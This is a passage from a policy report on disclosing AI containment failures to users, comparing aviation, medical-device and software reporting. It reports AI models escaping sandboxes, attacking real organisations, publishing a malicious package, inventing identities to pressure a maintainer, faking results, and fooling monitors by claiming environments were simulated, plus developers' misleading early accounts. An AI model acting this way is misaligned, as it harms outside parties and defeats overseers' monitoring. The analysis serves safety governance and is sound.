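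Some evidence suggests that reports to regulators protect the public. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares reporting in nine American industries, cites a 2023 study of laws that made companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the laws made companies more careful. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

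The study supports telling regulators but does not show that this is enough, since states generally also required companies to notify the people whose data had leaked. Much also depends on the regulator, which Kolt and colleagues say should be independent and able to keep reports secure, understand them and act on them. The American body closest to this role is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which tests AI models. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics worry that this could mute its findings.

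A better-funded regulator might force a developer to repair or withdraw a model, but it could not make every decision that protects users. A wholesaler, for example, decides whether its agent should have access to the company bank account and whether a member of staff should approve each payment. The wholesaler will make those decisions badly if only the regulator knows that the agent has misused credentials before.

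### Whether publicity discourages developers from looking

Evidence of a containment failure is often in the developer's own logs, and finding it takes work. A developer that searches thoroughly and publishes the results may therefore look worse than one that doesn't search. Anthropic's search for milder cases led to bad headlines and a rebuke from the Philadelphia police in October. A competitor with equally unreliable models that had never checked its logs would have drawn less criticism.

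This incentive is a particular problem for near misses, because nobody outside the company is likely to discover them. They are also a large source of evidence. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. The proportions may differ for AI, but a developer that waits for a harmful event will almost certainly have missed earlier warnings.

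Wei and Heim also find that fear of reprisal or a damaged reputation is one of the main reasons people don't report incidents. Few reporting systems succeed both at helping an industry learn about its failures and at holding people responsible for them, because the two aims require different rules. A pilot is unlikely to report her own mistake to an agency that may fine her for it. Wei and Heim suggest that an industry may need separate systems for learning and accountability.

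Most of this evidence concerns individuals such as nurses and pilots, who may lose their jobs if they report a mistake. It's less clear that a large company behaves the same way. A company may gain from a reputation for honesty, and publicity can make it search harder, as OpenAI's post did for Anthropic. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that developers disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them, so outside attention probably helped prompt those disclosures.

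Publicity therefore seems more likely to suppress reports of near misses than reports of break-ins, which leave traces on others' systems. Confidentiality would also be hard to guarantee after an incident that involves outsiders, because they can disclose it themselves, as Hugging Face and the State Department both did. The state laws that keep developers' reports confidential would not have stopped them.

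### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA, which does not regulate airlines, took over collecting the reports.

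The result was the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has since received more than two million reports. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for a voluntary system run by a body that is not a regulator. It works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, flight attendant, mechanic or anyone else involved in aviation tells NASA about an unsafe event. The report form includes an identification strip with the person's name and contact details.
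2. Analysts with aviation experience read the report, and may telephone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA returns the strip, stamped with the date, as proof of filing. It keeps no copy, and removes details from the report that could identify the people or airline involved.
4. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can correct it, without naming the reporter.
5. NASA adds many of the anonymised reports to a database that anyone can search online.

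In return, the FAA may not use the report, or information derived from it, to take action against the reporter. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation but will normally waive any fine or licence suspension. To qualify, the person must have broken the rule inadvertently and filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have become aware of it. People cannot get the waiver if the FAA has found them in violation during the previous five years, or if their conduct shows a lack of competence.

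Accidents and criminal offences are excluded altogether. If someone reports one, NASA passes the report to the relevant authorities with the name still attached.

ASRS is good evidence that people admit more when they are unlikely to be punished. But it keeps secret only who made a mistake, and any passenger can read what happened in its database. It also protects individuals, while Kolt's proposal concerns reports by companies. The closest equivalent in AI would be a channel for laboratory staff, such as those at OpenAI who saw agents using a message board in May. The EU gives aviation staff similar protection but makes some reports compulsory. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites this as evidence that the law can require people to report without punishing them when they do.

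ASRS has been hard to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 railway companies took part. They doubt that AI developers would be much more willing to join, because competition may discourage them from sharing information. The FAA runs other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

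Aviation treats serious accidents differently. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates them, opens much of its evidence to the public and publishes its findings on the probable cause. It withholds cockpit voice recordings but publishes the relevant parts of the transcript. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* calls for an independent board to investigate significant AI incidents. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey has since proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks. The Hugging Face attack was more like an accident than a pilot's slip, so the aviation comparison favours a public account of it.

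Leniency for companies has a worse record. Under a separate FAA programme, airlines can avoid penalties by disclosing and correcting their own violations. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines used it to report that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, and Southwest kept flying the uninspected planes for several more days. Six of them had cracks. The public learned of this a year later, after two FAA inspectors had taken their concerns to Congress. The regulator had the report but failed to protect passengers because the supervisor was too close to the airline.

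### When confidential reports hid a danger

Medical devices provide another test of whether telling the regulator is enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally puts manufacturers' reports of injuries and malfunctions in a public database. From the late 1990s, it let the makers of some devices instead send summaries of well-known problems, which it did not publish. In 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016.

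One of the devices was the surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue inside the body. According to Kaiser Health News, the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden one. A surgeon who checked the public database would have concluded that staplers rarely failed. Even a former head of the FDA said he had not known about the programme.

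The FDA sensibly accepted summaries so that its analysts did not have to read thousands of nearly identical reports, and manufacturers still had to report deaths individually. But the agency could have done this without hiding the summaries from surgeons. After the story appeared, the FDA ended the programme, published the old data and later tightened its rules for staplers.

The stapler case counts against the claim that experts can protect users without informing them. Surgeons who didn't know that staplers often malfunctioned could have chosen a different device or prepared for a misfire if they had been told. They also had less reason to suspect the stapler when something went wrong, so they may have reported fewer problems. Business customers of an AI developer are in a similar position, because they can restrict an agent's access and may notice failures that the developer has missed.

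The FDA case is weaker evidence against the candour argument, because the FDA did not hide the reports to encourage honesty and manufacturers had to send it information about malfunctions anyway. They might have reported less if the system had been voluntary and public.

### Whether reports would become evidence in lawsuits

A candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that these facts could be as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. Companies that expect lawsuits may also write less down, which would leave investigators with less evidence.

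It is unclear how much legal risk AI developers face. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, describes a debate over whether to hold them liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, FTC regulations or new laws. The Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded their authorised access. Fischer and Presta argue that this leaves no clear culprit when an agent acts by itself. But the uncertainty may still deter companies from reporting failures, because they cannot predict the legal consequences.

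Hiding reports from users would do little to solve this problem. A regulator that receives a report may bring its own case, and a person who was harmed can ask a court for the developer's records whether or not users have seen a summary. Litigation can also keep dangers from the public. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have hidden product defects through confidential settlements and broad protective orders, which restrict who may see the evidence in a case.

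Limiting the use of incident reports as evidence would address the fear of lawsuits more directly. Federal law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, although litigants can use the facts its investigators gather. The board can therefore publish its conclusions about the cause of an accident without settling who must pay. Congress could protect official reports on AI incidents in the same way and still let customers read them.

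Safe harbours could go further by protecting the developer itself. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving companies that disclose near misses liability protection, or credit with regulators for good faith. The public would lose little, because a near miss has no victim to compensate. After a break-in, however, protecting the developer from liability could leave the victim to pay for the repairs.

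The Trump administration's AI task force discussed legal relief on 12 November 2026, but accounts differ about who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic article based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a request that agencies limit liability for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. According to Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, the relief is for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. CNA similarly refers to providers of critical infrastructure. A hospital attacked by an agent might deserve leniency from its regulator, but the case for relieving the agent's developer is much weaker, unless the relief covers only what the developer admits in its report.

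### Whether details would help attackers

An incident report may describe a software flaw that an agent used, credentials that still work, or a way around a developer's monitoring. Publishing these details too early could help criminals repeat the attack. Developers also train models on text from the web, so a detailed account of an escape might teach a later model how to escape.

The software industry has long dealt with the first of these dangers through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company responsible and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. Without a deadline, some companies would leave flaws unfixed for years. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and companies handle such reports, normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix is ready.

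Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw it reports. If they meet that deadline, the team usually waits 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that users can install it. Companies get only seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Since July 2025, the team has also announced its reports within about a week of making them, naming the company, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details.

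This practice is good evidence against the claim that security requires keeping users uninformed. Software companies routinely publish details of flaws after a delay, and users can learn that a problem exists well before they learn how it works. A developer could likewise announce that a particular version had used credentials without permission, while withholding the credentials and the method. An attacker would learn very little from the announcement, but a customer could restrict the agent's access the same day.

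Wei and Heim note that engineers can patch a security flaw in ordinary software, whereas a model's unsafe behaviour is probabilistic and harder to correct. OpenAI can close a hole in a sandbox, but it may never be able to show that its agents have entirely stopped looking for holes. A fixed deadline for publishing would prevent a developer from keeping an incident secret indefinitely because it hasn't yet fixed the model's behaviour.

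### What developers may withhold, and for how long

The arguments about candour, lawsuits and security justify withholding different things. *Beyond Predictable Paths* proposes adjusting the detail in a report according to whether it is for public release, for reproducing the event or for a court case. The length of any delay should also depend on the information:

| Information | How long a developer may keep it from users | Main reason |
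|---|---|---|
| Name of an employee who reports an honest mistake | Permanently | Candour |
| Working credentials | Until someone revokes them | Security |
| Technical details of an unfixed software flaw | Until users have had time to install a fix, or until a fixed deadline of about 90 days | Security |
| Identity of an affected organisation | Until it has secured its systems, or longer if it asks | Protecting the victim |
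| Full transcripts and logs | Usually permanently, with access for investigators and courts | Security and privacy |
| Model design and training methods | As long as they remain commercially sensitive | Trade secrets |
| Developer's name in a near-miss report | Permanently in most cases, if a regulator publishes the lessons | Candour |
| The fact that a version on sale was involved in a serious failure | Days, or a few weeks at most | Time to warn victims and stop the immediate danger |

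The case for confidentiality is strongest for near misses, because reporting them depends most on voluntary honesty. A regulator could publish what happened without naming the developer, as NASA does for airlines. Anonymity would be harder to preserve in an industry with so few large companies, so the regulator may have to combine some cases or leave out identifying details. But if a near miss revealed a serious danger in a model already in use, the developer would still need to warn users.

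The case for not telling users is weakest for the basic facts of a serious failure involving a model on sale. Other people may reveal the failure anyway, naming the version gives attackers little help, and Congress can limit the use of official reports in court. A developer may not know the cause within a few weeks, but it can publish what it knows and correct the account later. Air accident investigators usually release preliminary facts within about a month, but often take more than a year to explain the cause.

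Any time limit should start when the developer discovers the failure, and only a regulator should be able to extend it. If a developer could always wait until it finished investigating, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, it could delay telling its customers by investigating slowly.

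## The case for giving users a limited, checked record

As a compromise between publishing everything and telling only regulators, a developer would have to give users a short account of each serious failure involving a model they can use. Someone other than the developer would check the account, while the technical detail and most near misses would go to regulators.

Officials do not yet treat users as a separate audience. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as formal notice to a government body. It defines information sharing as an exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and ordinary customers take part in neither process.

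### Which failures would qualify

The record has to be short enough for people to read. In May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some were sandbox escapes, but others involved faked results. Anthropic found that recent Claude models found reasons to disregard a rule or constraint, usually in minor ways, in roughly 2–4% of training episodes. Including all of this in the record would make the break-ins hard to find.

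In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compare reporting systems in health, transport and digital security. They recommend limiting mandatory AI reports at first to narrowly defined, severe events, because broad criteria overwhelm agencies with low-priority reports. Customers have even less time than agencies to sort through such reports.

A good test of severity for users is whether the same action would have been serious if the model had taken it while working for a customer. This is better than judging by harm, which depends partly on luck. Only a spam filter kept the invented murder tip from reaching a detective. According to National Law Review, the October federal guidance gives unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised communications with outsiders as examples of control incidents, and most customers would want to know about either.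 The murder tip would meet the test because a false report from a company's agent could get the company into trouble with the police, but a half-completed visa form probably would not.

The Hugging Face attack would qualify because GPT-5.6 Sol took part. A failure involving only an internal research model would also qualify if that model shared a base or training with one on sale.

Supporters of confidential reporting may reply that even short public entries would discourage developers from looking for failures. The threshold partly answers this objection, because near misses, where candour matters most, would be reported only to the regulator. Developers should also have to publish how many test runs they reviewed, even if they found nothing, so that customers can tell a clean record from an unexamined one.

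A reporting system can also publish its data and still legally protect the people who report. Gailmard and colleagues list US systems for drugs and vaccines that do both, giving people who report voluntarily protection from civil liability. Most of that protection covers healthcare providers, who did not make the product, so it is weaker evidence about how a developer would behave. A developer might still respond to publication by keeping fewer logs, so regulators would have to set a minimum period for keeping them.

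### What each entry would contain

METR wants investigators of serious incidents to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. Users need those facts too, but METR's further questions, such as how an agent's reasoning developed or whether several agents colluded, are better left to specialists.

An entry has to name related models because developers sell closely related models under different names. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog review of Anthropic's documentation, explains that the two products are the same underlying model, as in previous editions, and that Mythos has more permissive safeguards. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that only selected organisations could use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was released more widely. Most people affected by an entry about Mythos 5 would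 therefore be Fable 5 customers, who would not find it if it named only Mythos 5.

The record should describe the cause of each failure in enough detail to show whether the model used an open internet connection or broke through a barrier, without explaining how to repeat the attack. It should also separate fixes to the test environment from fixes to the model, because customers receive only the model.

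The table below is a sample entry for the malicious software package that Mythos 5 published, based mainly on Anthropic's accounts of July and September 2026. The right-hand column lists what those accounts leave open.

| Field | Entry | Cannot be filled |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Mythos 5 | Whether the tested version was identical to the one sold |
| Relatives on sale | Claude Fable 5: same underlying model, stricter safeguards | – |
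| Date | Between April and July 2026; Anthropic found it on 24 July | Exact date |
| Testing or customer use | Testing: a hacking exercise of a kind Anthropic runs before release | – |
| Safeguards | Safety training on; classifiers and misuse monitoring off | – |
| What the model did | Published a malicious package on a public software registry, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's live database | – |
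| Harm | 15 outside systems ran the package, all of them probably security vendors' scanners; the registry removed it within about an hour | What data the model saw; cost to the company |
| Cause | People left an internet connection open by mistake; the model explained away evidence that its targets were real | Why the model reasoned this way |
| Fix | Stricter isolation, monitoring and rules for testing partners; new pre-release tests for this behaviour | Whether Anthropic changed Mythos 5 itself |
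| Runs reviewed | 141,006 at first, later about 481 million transcripts; one run in this incident | Number of comparable Mythos 5 runs |
| Notice | Anthropic began telling affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July | Whether customers received a direct notice |
| Checked by | METR agreed to investigate | METR's findings on this incident |

The most important missing information for a Mythos 5 customer is whether Anthropic changed the model. Isolating the test environment makes another escape from it less likely, but it does not protect a company that has deliberately given the model internet access.

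The number of runs reviewed could also mislead. The 481 million transcripts came from many models and included training and tests unrelated to hacking, so one serious Mythos 5 run among them does not give a failure rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a more useful figure for a different test, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. An entry should count runs of the same version under similar conditions.

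The last field stays open because METR's November report on Anthropic covered the speed of AI development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report was separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents.

### Whether developers could choose the wording

People who want users to have the whole record object that a summary lets the developer choose how to present an incident. Anthropic's two accounts of the break-ins show that this is a real problem. In July, the company said they were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and wrote that Claude had believed its targets were part of a simulation. In September, it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written, and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

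The July account also described as encouraging the fact that the internal research model had stopped once it identified its target as real. When Anthropic later re-ran that moment many times, the same model stopped in only about 5.5% of runs. The account was correct that the model had stopped, but a customer would have wrongly concluded from it that the model would usually do so.

Early explanations can also spread to other records. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments and does not mention the models' reasoning.

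Fixed fields would leave less room for favourable wording, because most of them require facts. US vehicle recall rules go further by prescribing some of the sentences in the letter to owners and forbidding the manufacturer from suggesting in it that there is no defect. An AI regulator could likewise require a plain statement of what the model did without permission, and make the developer put its interpretation in a separate, labelled box. The record should keep earlier versions of each entry so that readers can see what the developer has corrected.

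Identifying the cause would still require judgement, but that is also true with a full record. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, which contains more than 1,800 actions. Its researchers had that transcript in July and reached their later view only after weeks of experiments. Few customers could have identified the cause better from the transcript alone.

### Who would check for omissions

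Checking a published entry against the developer's evidence is much easier than finding a failure the developer left out. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters reported it. Anthropic accidentally omitted its January break-in, and preparing for METR's review was enough to reveal it.

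Anthropic then scanned its 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as serious.

However, a model may share a blind spot with the models it reviews. When Anthropic tested another of its Claude-based monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted Mythos 5's written claim that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed the written reasoning, it flagged about half. An outside checker should therefore search a sample of the logs with a different method and publish what it searched. It could not certify that hundreds of millions of transcripts contain no other failure.

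Outside accounts of the 2026 incidents have included information that developers' accounts did not. The blogger thezvi (2026) complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's own report mostly confirmed what people already knew, and found METR's report far more revealing.

In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. Kumari reports that, in the institute's later experiments, the model kept attempting attacks after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people unrelated to the test. In Anthropic's September experiments on the malicious package, by contrast, one unambiguous line stating that a host was on the public internet always stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. These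 findings do not contradict each other, because the experiments concerned different incidents. But a customer who had read only Anthropic's September analysis would probably trust a clear warning too much.

METR could do some of this checking, but it currently depends on developers' cooperation. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes METR as charity-funded and says it takes no payment for its work, although developers give it access to their models and free usage. Anthropic also removed material from METR's November report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says, "We redacted a lot", and accepts that this made METR's work harder to check.

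McCandlish's reasons were commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping others to develop AI faster. These are reasonable grounds for withholding research methods, but they hardly apply to the name of a model version or the harm it did. Developers should therefore not be able to redact the user's entry. The Vanguard USA reports that the October guidance already recommends that developers work with independent auditors. For this record, a regulator should choose the checker and give it a legal right to see the logs, so that the checker does not need the developer's invitation.

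Affected organisations could also use their own activity logs to confirm or dispute the developer's description of the harm before the checker approves it. TechRadar's commentary advises companies to keep such logs where agents cannot alter them, and to treat an agent's own account as a claim instead of evidence.

### How soon users would hear

Anthropic published its July account six days after identifying the three break-ins, which shows that a developer can release basic facts quickly, but Anthropic later blamed that haste for some of its mistakes. It would be best for developers to publish in two steps. Within about two weeks of discovering a serious failure, the developer would name the model version and describe the safeguards, the known harm and any precautions users should take. It would add the cause and the fix after investigating them.

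The first notice would need a clear "not yet checked" label. The AI Security Institute and Anthropic published their fuller reports on the institute's Mythos 5 incident 80 days after the first report. Waiting for a check of that depth would leave customers uninformed for longer than the 70-day median that Manifold Security found. Hal Lonas, technology chief at the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", though he accepted that companies need some time to fix weaknesses.

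### How users would find the record

A direct notice reaches people who already use a model, while a register helps those who are choosing one. US vehicle recalls provide both. The manufacturer must write to owners within 60 days of reporting a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, even if no repair is ready. Anyone can enter a vehicle's identification number on the agency's website to see whether it has an unrepaired recall.

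None of the existing sources of information about AI models works as well for someone looking up a particular version:

| Source | Who compiles it | Can a user look up one version? | Does it add later failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | Yes, by name | Not routinely |
| AI Incident Database | A non-governmental project | Only if reports named the version | Yes |
| OECD incident monitor | The OECD, with AI-generated entries | Not for Anthropic's break-ins | Yes |
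| US vehicle recalls | Manufacturers and the regulator | Yes, by vehicle number | Yes, until the owner has the repair done |

Developers describe a model's abilities and test results in a system card, usually when they release the model. These cards are easy to find, but one written for a launch cannot include failures the developer discovers later. According to thezvi, the card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful packages on public registries. That section is useful to a buyer of Mythos 5.2, but someone still using Mythos 5 would have to think of reading a later model's card to find it. Anthropic has promised a regular process for publishing findings about its models that are not in their system cards.

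The AI Incident Database collects and publishes accounts of harm from AI systems. Gailmard and colleagues classify it as voluntary, with no formal legal protection for people who report. The database groups material by incident, so it is better for studying a type of failure than for checking a product. Users can find a particular model version only if an account names it, and most disclosures do not name the version.

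The entry on Anthropic in the OECD's monitor shows how much a user can miss. It refers to "Claude AI models" without naming a version, and has no fields for safeguards or fixes. It lists the system's task as "Event/anomaly detection", although the models were trying to break into computers. The OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its official views.

The vehicle recall system is the best model for a register, but it depends on every vehicle having a permanent number. AI products would need to display the exact version in use, including in chat apps where the developer changes it without the customer doing anything. An AI register should also keep an entry after the developer announces a fix, because a change in a model's behaviour is harder to confirm than the replacement of a fuel pump.

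An independent body should run the register so that entries survive when a developer withdraws a product. Customers should also get a direct notice when a containment failure makes their agents' access risky. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can rely on the register and doesn't need an email about a break-in during a hacking test.

### What business customers would receive

A company that runs agents or builds products on a model can use more detail than a consumer can. Under a confidentiality agreement, the developer could share details such as the tools involved, the order of events, warning signs to look for in the company's own logs, and settings that would have prevented the failure.

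Anthropic's coding product has an automatic mode that screens an agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones. In its September analysis, the company estimated that this mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. A business deciding whether to let an agent work unattended would want those figures, though they would mean little to most consumers.

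Contracts are a practical way to deliver this extra information. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also recommended common formats for documenting incidents. The workshop report stresses keeping detailed records of the models, agents and outside services in use. A company would need these records to match an incident entry to its own systems.

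If developers give the detailed report only to customers who can negotiate for it, small wholesalers will not get the information that banks do. Any business that gives an agent comparable access should be able to get the same report on the same terms. Firms that build on the model also need permission to pass the basic entry to their own customers, who may not know which developer's model they are using.

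## Whether a past failure tells a user anything about the model in use

A business that finds an entry about a hacking test in its agent's record still has to decide how relevant it is to the agent in its accounts department. Supporters of disclosure tend to assume it is very relevant. Developers reply that the test used an unusual version of the model under unusual conditions. Both sides have some evidence, and the published failure rates are less conclusive than they seem.

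### Which versions share a history

An agent's behaviour depends partly on its model and partly on the safeguards and surroundings it runs in. A failure therefore belongs in a deployed model's history to the extent that its cause is still present. Every product built on a model inherits any tendency the model has to push past limits, but not a laboratory's open internet connection. Most of the failures of 2026 had both kinds of cause.

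Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested Fable 5's classifiers on the three break-ins it announced in July 2026 and found that they would have blocked each one almost immediately, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When given only the model's actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of its turns in each case, and one flag is enough to end a session. A Fable 5 customer is therefore very unlikely to see these particular attacks.

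Fable 5's history should still include the Mythos 5 break-in. The classifiers look for hacking, but in Anthropic's later simulations Mythos 5 also tried to escape its sandbox in 59% of runs involving other work, such as software and data engineering. Anthropic considers the behaviour behind the break-ins unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The engineering result weakens that reassurance for anyone who uses Fable 5 to write code, although Anthropic designed those tasks so that the model could not finish them without testing the sandbox's limits.

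A past failure is much weaker evidence about the model in use if it involved a different model from the same family. Mythos 5.1 made no attempt to escape in the same engineering simulation. In a simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks how a developer trains a model strongly affects how much it cheats, and that capability alone does not explain the amount of cheating.

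In one experiment, Anthropic continued training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 with a wider range of exercises in respecting limits, such as accepting failure when something legitimately blocks a task. It then scored how far each model distorted the evidence to justify a course of action, from 1 (best) to 10. The half-trained copy averaged about 5.2 before the extra exercises and about 2.8 after them, while the finished Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. Different training can also make a model worse. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flawed scoring, and it attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did.

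For the same reason, the January break-in by an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 is fairly weak evidence about the version customers bought. Claude Opus 5's average on the same scale fell from about 4.4 early in one stage of training to 1.7 late in it. But further training does not always remove the problem. The finished Opus 4.6 still scored among the worst of Anthropic's commercial models.

GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the Hugging Face attack belongs in Sol's history, with a note that OpenAI had made the model less likely to refuse hacking requests. The internal model that drove most of the attack is harder to place. Its behaviour is some evidence about any product that shares its base or much of its training, but customers can learn very little from it if OpenAI abandoned that line of training. Customers cannot work out how the models are related, so a developer that wants to leave an internal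 model out of a product's history should have to state the relationship.

A successor can also be more dangerous than its predecessor without being more inclined to break rules. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. An attack that Sol failed at might work for a later model, so an older version's record of failed attempts gives users little reassurance about its successor.

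### Why the published rates cannot be ranked

Anthropic found three break-ins in 141,006 runs of tests that were mostly meant to be offline. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July test in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Both tests included Mythos 5, so the difference in rates does not show that the models in AISI's test were thousands of times more dangerous.

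AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated internet, again without classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker slips malicious code into software that others install.

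Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity tests, where cheating means taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that an OpenAI simulation based on its staff's coding tasks produced 73 flags for serious misbehaviour by Sol and 34 for Astra, across 54,218 tasks.

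| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, live internet | Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 1 of 35 runs (2.9%) | – | 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| AISI, cheating in cybersecurity tests | Attempted out-of-scope or prohibited action | 12.6% | – | – |
| AISI, simulated internet | Completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% | – |
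| OpenAI, simulated coding tasks | Flag for serious misbehaviour | 0.13% | 0.06% | – |
| Anthropic, simulated hacking exercise | At least one severely harmful action | – | – | 82% |

A dash means that there is no figure to compare.

Sol's rates range from 0.13% to 12.6%, a nearly hundredfold difference. Much of this comes from what the testers counted. An attempt to cheat is a much lower bar than a completed attack, and an automated monitor's flag on a coding task is a different measure again. Runs also vary in length. Those in Anthropic's four break-ins each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which gave the model far more opportunities to go wrong than a short task would.

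The tests also put different amounts of pressure on the models. In AISI's July test, the task was hard, and a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Anthropic's simulated exercise had no permitted solution at all, and an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every run of that exercise in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. It is therefore hard to know how the model would have acted if it had thought everything was real.

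Small changes in instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. When Anthropic replayed moments from the Opus 4.7 break-in, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Customers who state an agent's limits clearly may therefore see far fewer failures than the tests suggest. But clear limits don't prevent every failure, since Astra still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote its instructions to list exactly what was in scope.

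Comparing two models within a single test avoids many of these problems, but the result may not hold in another test. Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol in AISI's simulation, but received fewer than half as many serious flags in OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* also reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. OpenAI has an interest in its newer model looking safer, but both results could be correct, since Astra may behave better in routine work and worse in a difficult hacking exercise.

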